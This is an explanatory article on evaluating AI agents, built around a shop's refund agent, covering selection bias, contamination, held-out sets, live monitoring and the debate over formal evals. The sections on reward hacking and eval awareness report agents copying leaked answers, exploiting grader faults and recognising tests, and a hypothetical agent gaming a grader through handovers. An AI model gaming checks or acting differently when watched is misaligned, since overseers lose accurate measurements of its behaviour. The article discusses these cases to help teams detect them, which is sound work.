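A team can also measure a gain when no version has learned anything. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of its instructions, all of which truly pass 70% of tasks, and scores each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best version will appear to pass

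70 + 1.54 × 4.6 = 77%.

The team would report a seven-point gain that doesn't exist. With 60 versions, about as many as a typical Meta-Harness search tests, the multiplier is 2.3 and the winner will appear to pass about 81% of tasks. Ding and colleagues say the standard rule in these searches is to keep the version that scores highest on the tuning tasks.

The calculation changes if all ten versions attempt the same 100 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and no version gains on the others. A version can only pull ahead on tasks where the versions' results differ. If two equally good versions get different results on a share f of n tasks, the winner's expected advantage is

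1.54 × √(f / 2n).

If two versions each passed 70% of tasks and their results were independent, they would differ on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of tasks, which gives the same seven points. The shop's versions A and B differed on only 14%. At that rate, luck adds about four points to the best score, and the best of ten versions will appear to pass 74%. A search that rewrites whole harnesses will probably produce versions that differ on more tasks, so luck will add more to the winner's score.

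Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes luck from random variation between trials. But the winner may also happen to suit those 100 tasks, and only running it on new tasks can reveal that.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is a fair estimate as long as nobody has used the held-out tasks to choose the version. Suppose the shop runs all ten versions on its 20 held-out tasks and releases the one that scores best. If the versions again differ on 14% of tasks, the winner will score about 79%, even though its true pass rate is still 70%. The overestimate is larger than before because the set is smaller.

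This can happen even if nobody reads the held-out tasks. If the team checks one version a week and revises the instructions whenever the held-out score is disappointing, it has made much the same selection after ten weeks. Each decision to keep or drop a version fits the agent a little more closely to those 20 tasks. The team should count how often it acts on the held-out score. After a few times, it can move those tasks into the tuning set and write new held-out tasks.

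### Passing without doing the work

Tuning can also exploit faults in the grader, because it keeps whichever version scores well. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts a handover to a human in ten of the shop's 100 tasks. Version A handles 70 tasks properly and never uses the loophole. Version B handles only 65 properly but hands over those ten, so it scores 75 and the team picks the worse agent. Rerunning the eval tends to remove an advantage that came from luck, but B will keep this one, on old tasks and new ones, until somebody repairs the grader.

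*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists documented cases of such reward hacking in agent benchmarks. METR reported that some models found leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copied the grader's answers. Cursor measured how often models copied saved fixes on SWE-bench Pro, and the same copying occurred on SWE-bench, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

In these cases the agents exploited the benchmark while attempting it, whether or not anyone had tuned them on it. Training against a flawed grader can make this more common, as Cursor saw when its model learned to recover deleted code from leftover files.

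### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Even a team that never tunes on a benchmark may be using a model that has already seen its answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after engineers had screened them for faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

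OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked features that the description left out. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score on the full benchmark would be about 84%.

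The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

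OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution from little more than the task's ID.

The two faults make each other worse, because an engineer's correct fix fails without "edit_only", while a model that remembers the release notes passes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Its examples are convincing, but it didn't estimate how many points any model gained from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later found many broken tasks there too.

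The shop's tasks are unlikely to be in any model's training data as long as the team keeps them private. If the team copied tasks word for word from τ-bench, the model might well have been trained on them.

### When a model recognises the test

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that when a model detects that its training environment is fake, it tries out tricks to earn more reward there. His account is informed, but he gives no figures or example traces.

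In the "edit_only" task in OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 evidently recognised that it was being tested. It wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although nobody had shown it the tests. The trace doesn't show whether it would have written different code for a real user.

If a model does behave differently, the eval measures a mixture. Suppose it recognises a share q of the test trials, passes a share a of those, and passes a share b of the rest. Then

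score = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

while real customers get b. If the refund agent recognises half of its trials and passes 90% of them, but passes only 70% of the others, it will score 80% and serve 70% of customers correctly. More trials would only make the team more certain of the 80%, and held-out tasks in the same environment would produce the same figure.

An eval can also make an agent look more reckless than it would be with real customers, if the agent takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation. A model can also be wrong about its setting. The Claude models that got into real computer systems in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation.

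The shop's test environment may contain obvious clues that it isn't real, such as order numbers that start at 1001 or a payment service that always replies instantly. The team could mix test traces with real ones, use a model to tell them apart, and remove the clues listed in its output. This takes little effort, but it can't show whether the agent was using those clues.

### Defences and what they cost

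The usual protection against fitting and luck is to split the tasks into three sets: one for tuning, one for choosing between versions, and one that stays unused until the choice is final. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, follows this principle by scoring only the final version on held-out tasks. If the shop holds out 100 tasks, it spends about 50 hours writing cases that it can't learn from while tuning, and the final score still has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

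Zhu and colleagues went further and reserved fresh tasks to check each round's result. That left only 49 of their 246 questions about government financial documents for tuning the harness. They held back another 76 for the final test, but the 95% interval for each method's final score was still almost 20 points wide.

Choosing a harness by its score on a separate validation set doesn't guarantee a better choice. Ding and colleagues compared the harness that scored best on the tuning tasks with the one that scored best on a validation set. Choosing by validation score improved the final test result in 10 of 16 cases and made it worse in the other six. A sealed test set is still worth having because it gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen version performs.

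New tasks from production replace those that are no longer useful, and they include requests that the original writer didn't anticipate. Adding 20 tasks a month would take the shop ten hours at half an hour each, including the time to remove customers' personal details. Running both the old and new versions of the agent on them once would cost $20. The team has to run both because this month's tasks may be harder than last month's. For benchmarks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let AI developers filter the text out of their training data.

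Hiding the grader from a tuning process makes the grader's faults harder to exploit, but also removes useful feedback. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve its own procedures and checks without seeing any benchmark scores. Its pass rate on 600 office-workflow tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.0%, while a search that used the scores reached 42.6%. The difference probably overstates how much hiding the grader hurts performance, because the search used scores from the same tasks the researchers then graded it on. A team can also compromise, as Ding and colleagues did, by showing the optimiser only the total score on the validation tasks and hiding the individual results and traces.

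Several different measures are harder to exploit than one. An agent may satisfy a faulty grader by handing over cases it should handle itself, but its handover rate might jump from 10% to 60%. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* also tests its harness on five benchmarks that the first stage of tuning never used. The shop could start more cheaply by rerunning its 100 tasks with the tool output in a different order, at $50 per version. However, each extra measure needs its own validation and adds false alarms. If five independent checks each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, about 23% of harmless changes would trigger at least one.

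Finally, somebody has to read traces of successes as well as failures, starting with the tasks that just flipped from fail to pass, since they produced the gain. Reading 20 traces at five minutes each takes under two hours. If an exploit appears in 10% of passing trials, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including it, but at 2% the chance falls to 33%. When the team finds a suspicious instruction, it can remove it and rerun the tasks, as Ding and colleagues did, to see how much of the gain disappears.

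## Are evals enough, or does only real use show whether an agent works?

An eval covers only the requests its writers foresaw or had already seen go wrong. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* lists others that a customer-support bot might receive after release. One customer wants to return something although the dog has chewed the box, another mixes Spanish into an English message, and a third reports both a missing parcel and an upcoming house move. Known kinds of failure will also keep occurring. A bot that handles 95% of 5,000 daily conversations correctly still fails 250 times a day. At the same 5% failure rate, the kitchen shop would have 150 failures in its 3,000 monthly conversations, and reading every conversation to find them would take 250 hours.

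The shop has four other ways to learn how the agent is doing:

| Method | Delay for the shop | Main bias | Failure that the others would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a sample of live traces | Days | The grader may not know the right answer | A forbidden refund that pleases the customer |
| User feedback | Days to weeks | Few customers write, mostly about severe problems | A refund that never reaches the customer's bank |
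| A/B test | Weeks to months | Customers' behaviour stands in for correctness | A small rise in the share of customers who give up |
| Staff use | Hours to days, before release | Staff know the product and the policy | An irritating habit that no customer has met yet |

### Grading live traces

Suppose the head of support reads 100 random traces a month, which takes about eight hours. Around five will contain a failure, enough to estimate a rough failure rate. But a problem that affects one conversation in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in that sample. O'Reilly therefore advises teams to flag unusual conversations, such as very long ones or those in which the customer repeats a question. The shop still needs random traces, because it can't estimate its failure rate from flagged ones.

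Live traces are harder to grade than trials. In an eval, the team chose the delivery date and so knows the right refund, while in live traffic someone has to work out the refund. Code can do part of this for every conversation by comparing each refund with the order's prices and delivery date. It can't tell whether the kettle or the mugs were faulty, because that information is only in the conversation.

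Raindrop, which sells monitoring for agents, says in *Thoughts on Evals* that LLM judges are prohibitively expensive on live traffic. That depends on the volume. At the price Im paid, a small model could judge all of the shop's conversations for about $3.50 a month, though that judge passed nearly every failed conversation. Raindrop also objects that a judge evaluating one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern across millions, such as a fault that affects only one group of users. A team can look for such patterns by counting the verdicts for each group, but only if the verdicts are accurate. Raindrop itself trains small models to detect specific events, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop or replying in the wrong language.

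### Feedback, A/B tests and staff use

Customers report some errors far more readily than others. A customer who is refunded $50 for a $64 kettle will probably complain within days, but one who is refunded $82 probably won't. Anthropic says users rarely explain why something failed.

Users' behavior may be more informative than their survey answers. In an account published by USENIX, one company found that a score based on live use had a 67% correlation with whether users were still there 30 days later, compared with 34% for satisfaction surveys. These figures come from a single company, and retention is an imperfect measure of whether an agent works, since customers may stay with a shop whose agent gives too many refunds.

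An A/B test gives randomly chosen customers one of two versions and compares what happens. Anthropic says such tests take days or weeks, while Raindrop says teams get answers within hours. Either can be right, depending on traffic and the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers write again about the same problem, and the team hopes a new version will reduce that to 8%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change, each version needs

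n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 conversations.

The shop would need just over two months to collect 6,400 conversations, while a marketplace with 100,000 a month would need two days. The shop can't realistically detect smaller effects. Cursor's live test of its coding model found a 3% relative drop in dissatisfied messages. To detect the same relative drop from a 10% base, the shop would have to run its test for more than eight years.

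Staff can use a new version before any customer does. At Anthropic, employees get new features of the coding agent Claude Code first, and a feature must reach a set number of active users and keep enough of them before release. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described this process to the software developer Simon Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). This works well when employees do the same work as customers. The shop's staff could pretend to have a leaking kettle, but they know the 30-day rule and have no money at stake.

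### Three changes that got past Claude Code's tests

Even a company with all of these methods can take weeks to find a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users between March and April 2026.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much less waiting |
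| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after an hour | March 26 | April 10 | No fault |
| Strict limits on the length of the agent's messages | April 16 | April 20 | No regressions in several weeks |

In the first case, the evals did measure a loss, but the team misjudged how much users would mind it. A capability score can't show how long a slightly better answer is worth waiting for.

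The second change was meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its actions. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

For the third fault, Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop. Running this broader set before release could have caught the fault. Users reported all three faults, but evals helped identify the harmful instruction. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evals for every change to the instructions and to have more employees use the public version.

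User reports didn't reveal the problem quickly or clearly either. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier fault that was outside the agent. Starting on August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Anthropic's evals missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

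Anthropic responded by planning to run evals continuously on its live systems. The shop could do a small version of this by sending ten regression tasks a day through its live agent, with a test customer and a fake payment account. At 50 cents a trial, that would cost $150 a month.

### From a live failure to a task

Suppose a customer bought a breakfast set for $90. The set contains a kettle that normally costs $64 and a toaster that costs $46, so the customer saved $20. The toaster is faulty, and the agent refunds $46. The customer is content, but the shop's accountant notices that the refund ignores the discount. The team could turn this into a task as follows:

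1. It saves the trace, the order record, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools, then replaces the customer's personal details with invented ones.
2. It decides on the right answer. The policy doesn't mention sets, so the head of support and the accountant agree that each item carries its share of the discount. The refund should be 46/110 × $90, or $37.64, and the team adds this rule to the policy.
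3. It recreates the order in the test database and writes instructions for the simulated customer, who mentions the toaster but not the set.
4. It runs the agent as it was on the day, with the old policy, ten times. If the agent fails eight trials, the task has captured the problem. If it passes all ten, either the failure is rare or the team has left out something that caused it.
5. It adds near misses, such as a toaster bought separately, for which $46 is correct, and puts a different set in the held-out tasks.
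6. It runs the agent with the new policy and repairs the harness if the agent still fails. Once the agent passes reliably, the task joins the regression suite.

The team should also search past orders for other refunds on sets, to learn whether this was a single case or one of many. After the fix, code can check every live refund on a set against the formula. Without that check, the team would know only that the agent handles the invented orders correctly.

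Some companies have automated much of this. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) of the video-editing company Descript describe evals that replay real users' projects and report quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change. Signs of user dissatisfaction now guide their development. When a code change causes an incident at Anthropic, Wu says, the team behind its automated code reviewer adds that change to an eval set so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss it.

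Not every failure should become an eval task. If the cause is a plain bug, the team can fix it and add a unit test. A check that needs a validated LLM judge takes much more work to build, so the failure has to be common or serious enough to justify it.

### The dispute over formal evals

During 2025, some developers argued that good products don't need formal evals. Their usual example was Claude Code. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said in Latent Space's *Claude Code* in May 2025 that it began as an experiment with no master plan. Cherny gave it to colleagues, watched the chart of daily internal users go "vertical" for days, and concluded that people outside the company should have it too.

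According to notes at jc-aiwiki on a company talk, Base44, which builds apps from users' descriptions, was profitable by April 2025 with a team of two and put off evals until it had enough staff and traffic to justify them. While the team was that small, its developers could sit with each test user.

Alex Reibman runs AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evals, but made the bluntest case against them in hacktrace's *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*. Reibman thinks most AI products need logging, quality assurance and taste. Scores for qualities like "relevancy" are little help in judging a particular product, and experts disagree about quality. An engineer at an AI voice company told Reibman that evals were "too core to our product experience to outsource". That is a good argument against buying ready-made metrics, but Reibman also recommends that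 teams build their own evals.

Raindrop argues that teams tend to add a task after they find a failure, so the eval becomes a list of problems they already know about. It quotes an engineer at the coding company Replit who says that such a dataset will "constantly lag behind" what users do. Raindrop recommends using about 100 tasks as a basic safety check, releasing to a small share of users, and monitoring closely. It also doubts that anybody could write evals for an agent that adapts to each of a million users. That seems right for matters of taste, but evals can still check rules that hold for everyone, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

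Another complaint was that evals go out of date. In pmdata's *The Return of the Eval*, a supporter of evals recalls teams that spent weeks labelling examples, only for a better model to make the failures disappear. That work can be wasted when the failures come from weak reasoning, but a better model won't fix failures caused by missing information, such as an undisclosed delivery date or the shop's rule about breakfast sets.

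### The reply

Husain and Shankar rejected the claim about Claude Code in the Lenny's Newsletter interview *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. The episode notes call the "you don't need evals" position misleading and say that staff use isn't enough for most AI products. Anthropic's account partly supports both sides. Claude Code started with fast changes based on feedback from staff and users. Anthropic later added evals, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for broader ones such as overcomplicating code.

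By July 2026, the Claude Code team was running a suite of outside evals and a larger internal one. The team was also writing evals for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts of a task to ask whether to continue. Wu still didn't claim complete confidence that a change to the instructions improves the product.

Some defenders of evals count informal checks too. When Aakash, in *Evals are the new PRD*, mentioned product leaders who had succeeded on "vibes" alone, Braintrust's chief executive, Ankur Goyal, replied that a vibe check is a form of eval. By that definition nobody can do without evals, but the reply doesn't help a team decide whether to write any down. LangWatch, another vendor, sets the definition aside in *Are evals dead?* and addresses that more useful question.

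Developers of coding agents also start with evals that other people have built. Anthropic tests its models on programming before Claude Code receives them, and the teams work closely together. According to Summify's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), which summarizes a discussion between Goyal and Vercel's Malte Ubl, companies inside AI labs have an advantage over outside developers because they can develop the agent and the model together. The speaker in a talk about Cline's coding agent, published by AI Engineer, advises teams to use other people's evals first and build their own last. Other people's evals would be of limited use to the shop, because no public benchmark contains its refund policy.

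### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Raindrop says it couldn't safely change its own product without evals, and Anthropic recommends monitoring, A/B tests and regularly reading traces. In a later talk, *Designing Agents* (Hylak, 2026), Raindrop co-founder Ben Hylak called for testing the whole system as well as tracking live problems. The two companies differ mainly on where to put additional effort.

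Whether evals are enough depends partly on who notices a failure. A programmer who builds a coding agent uses it all day and sees bad code at once. An engineer who builds a shop's refund agent never asks it for a refund, and a customer who receives too much money has no reason to report it.

The harm a failure does matters too. Raindrop compares monitoring to modern web software, where a company can fix a bug in minutes, unlike software on CD-ROMs, where a bug could last for years. A programmer can reject a coding agent's bad edit, but when an agent issues a mistaken refund, the money has left the shop's account before anyone fixes the agent.

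Traffic also limits how much a team can learn from real use. Raindrop suggests sending 1% of users to a new model and watching how frustrated they become. For the shop, that would be 30 conversations a month. If the new model made a certain mistake in one conversation in 50, there would be a 55% chance that the mistake appeared in none of the 30. The shop therefore has more reason than Cursor or Anthropic to test before release, though it still needs live traces to find out what to test.

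### Does the practice make agents better?

The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning similar teams to work with or without written evals and then comparing how their customers fared. Companies' success stories don't include such a comparison.

Anthropic describes three of its customers. Descript built its evals around three aims: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. It moved from grading by hand to LLM judges that people periodically recheck, and it now runs separate suites for quality and regressions. Bolt, which makes a tool for building apps, added evals only after its agent was in wide use. Within three months it had a system that analyses the agent's code, tests the resulting apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed instructions. The third is Qodo, the code-review company that replaced its eval.

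These reports show that companies find evals worth building, and Bolt's shows that a team can start building them late. None compares customer outcomes before and after the company adopted evals. Anthropic also chose the examples for a guide that recommends evals, so teams that gained nothing from them would be unlikely to appear in it.

Other accounts provide less evidence that readers can check. In *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale*, Catasta and Moran (2026) credit a loop of tests before and after release with "compounding overnight gains" at Replit. pmdata's essay reports that ChatGPT's precision in using a client's tools rose by more than 20 points, to 88%. However, the evals both guided the changes and measured the result, and the essay mentions no held-out set or control group.

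Controlled experiments have tested parts of the practice, such as the comparison of AgentDevel with and without its release gate. In an abstract for QCon AI, Emrick Donadei recommends running an agent with and without a given set of instructions, and reports that the pass rate rose from 33% to 100%, with fewer tokens and less time. That comparison tests the instructions, though, not whether teams with evals build better agents. The abstract also doesn't give the number of trials, so the percentages could come from one pass in three runs followed by three in three.

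The message limits in Claude Code's instructions may be the most useful single case. Anthropic compared the instructions with and without particular lines, found a loss that weeks of testing had missed, and reversed the change. This shows that a suitable eval can detect real harm, but also that a team can run an unsuitable one for weeks and feel confident.

### The 60–80% figure

Articles about evals often say that teams should spend 60% to 80% of their development time on them. The figure comes from hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), an answer on Husain's website that describes how much time the writers spent on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. The answer doesn't give the number of projects or explain how the time was measured. Willison (2025) quoted it on July 3, 2025, before the page's date of August 15.

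The figure has since become a rule. Pan (2026), in *LLM Evals*, tells readers to "budget 60-80%" of their AI development time for error analysis and evaluation. The original describes evaluation as part of development, like debugging, not a separate budget item. It also says that most of the effort goes into understanding failures and relatively little into building automated checks, so the figure doesn't justify spending most of that time writing graders.

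Husain and Shankar also give much smaller figures for the time needed. The notes to their interview mention 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. hamel.dev's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends spending half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. 60% to 80% of a 40-hour week is 24 to 32 hours. The figures are compatible only if the large one covers nearly all the work of finding and understanding faults while building a product, and the small one covers upkeep. Once its agent is stable, the shop should plan for something like the small one.

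### How many teams do it?

The newest survey figures come from LangChain, which sells evaluation software. *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (Pan, 2025), a post evidently updated since 2025, reports that 52% of organisations in LangChain's 2026 survey ran evals before release and 37% ran them on live traffic. In the same survey, 32% named quality as their main barrier to putting agents into production. The post gives no sample size.

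A survey by a tool vendor probably reaches many people who already use such tools, which would push the figures up. "Running evals" can also mean anything from a few saved prompts to a full test environment, and Raindrop has counted at least six uses of the word. The percentages don't show that the firms without evals are the ones with quality problems, so they don't establish the connection Pan sees between many firms struggling with quality and so few running evals. A firm may well start writing evals because its quality is poor.

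Donadei's bleaker impression is that most teams shipping skills for agents (packaged instructions for particular jobs) measure nothing. The study of open-source agent projects described earlier found prompts in only about 1% of tests, which is closer to Donadei's impression than to the survey. But the study covered only tests in public code, and companies may keep their evals elsewhere.

### Who writes the evals, and who keeps them running?

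After trying several arrangements, Anthropic settled on a central team that owns the infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks and run the evals. Anthropic also encourages product managers, customer-success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent. In the shop's case, one engineer would maintain the test database and the eval harness, and the support staff would describe refunds that went wrong.

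Many people can propose tasks, but someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Husain's website recommends a "benevolent dictator", a single domain expert who understands the users. This avoids long arguments about tone, but that person's blind spots will affect every grade. The shop could let the head of support decide ordinary cases and consult the accountant on cases involving money. Claude Code's instructions also have a named owner, who must approve any change.

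Reibman is probably right that few engineers or product experts want to label data. Maintaining evals is no more attractive, and a neglected suite soon gives wrong results. Suppose the shop's only eval engineer leaves, and the shop then extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days. The tasks with parcels that arrived 41 days ago still count a refusal as correct, so the agent fails them by following the new policy. Someone may then change the agent so that it refuses those customers again. More likely, the team will get used to seeing failures and ignore the next real one.

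Donadei proposes some protection against this. Domain experts should be able to write a task without an engineer, so that the knowledge stays with the people who have it. The team should specify the model, service and judge at each run rather than in the task file, so that nobody has to edit hundreds of tasks when a model is retired. Results should also distinguish between failed tasks, judge errors, infrastructure errors, timeouts and reward hacking, so that a newcomer knows where to look.

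The shop can label each task with the policy rule it tests and the person who approved the answer, so that if the 30-day rule changes, the team can find the tasks to review. A second employee can run the whole suite once a month using only the written instructions, which will reveal any steps the engineer didn't write down. If a task no longer affects any decision, the team can run it less often or delete it, as O'Reilly advises for metrics that always pass. But it should keep rare cases where a mistake would be expensive, such as the impostor, even if the agent has passed them for a year.
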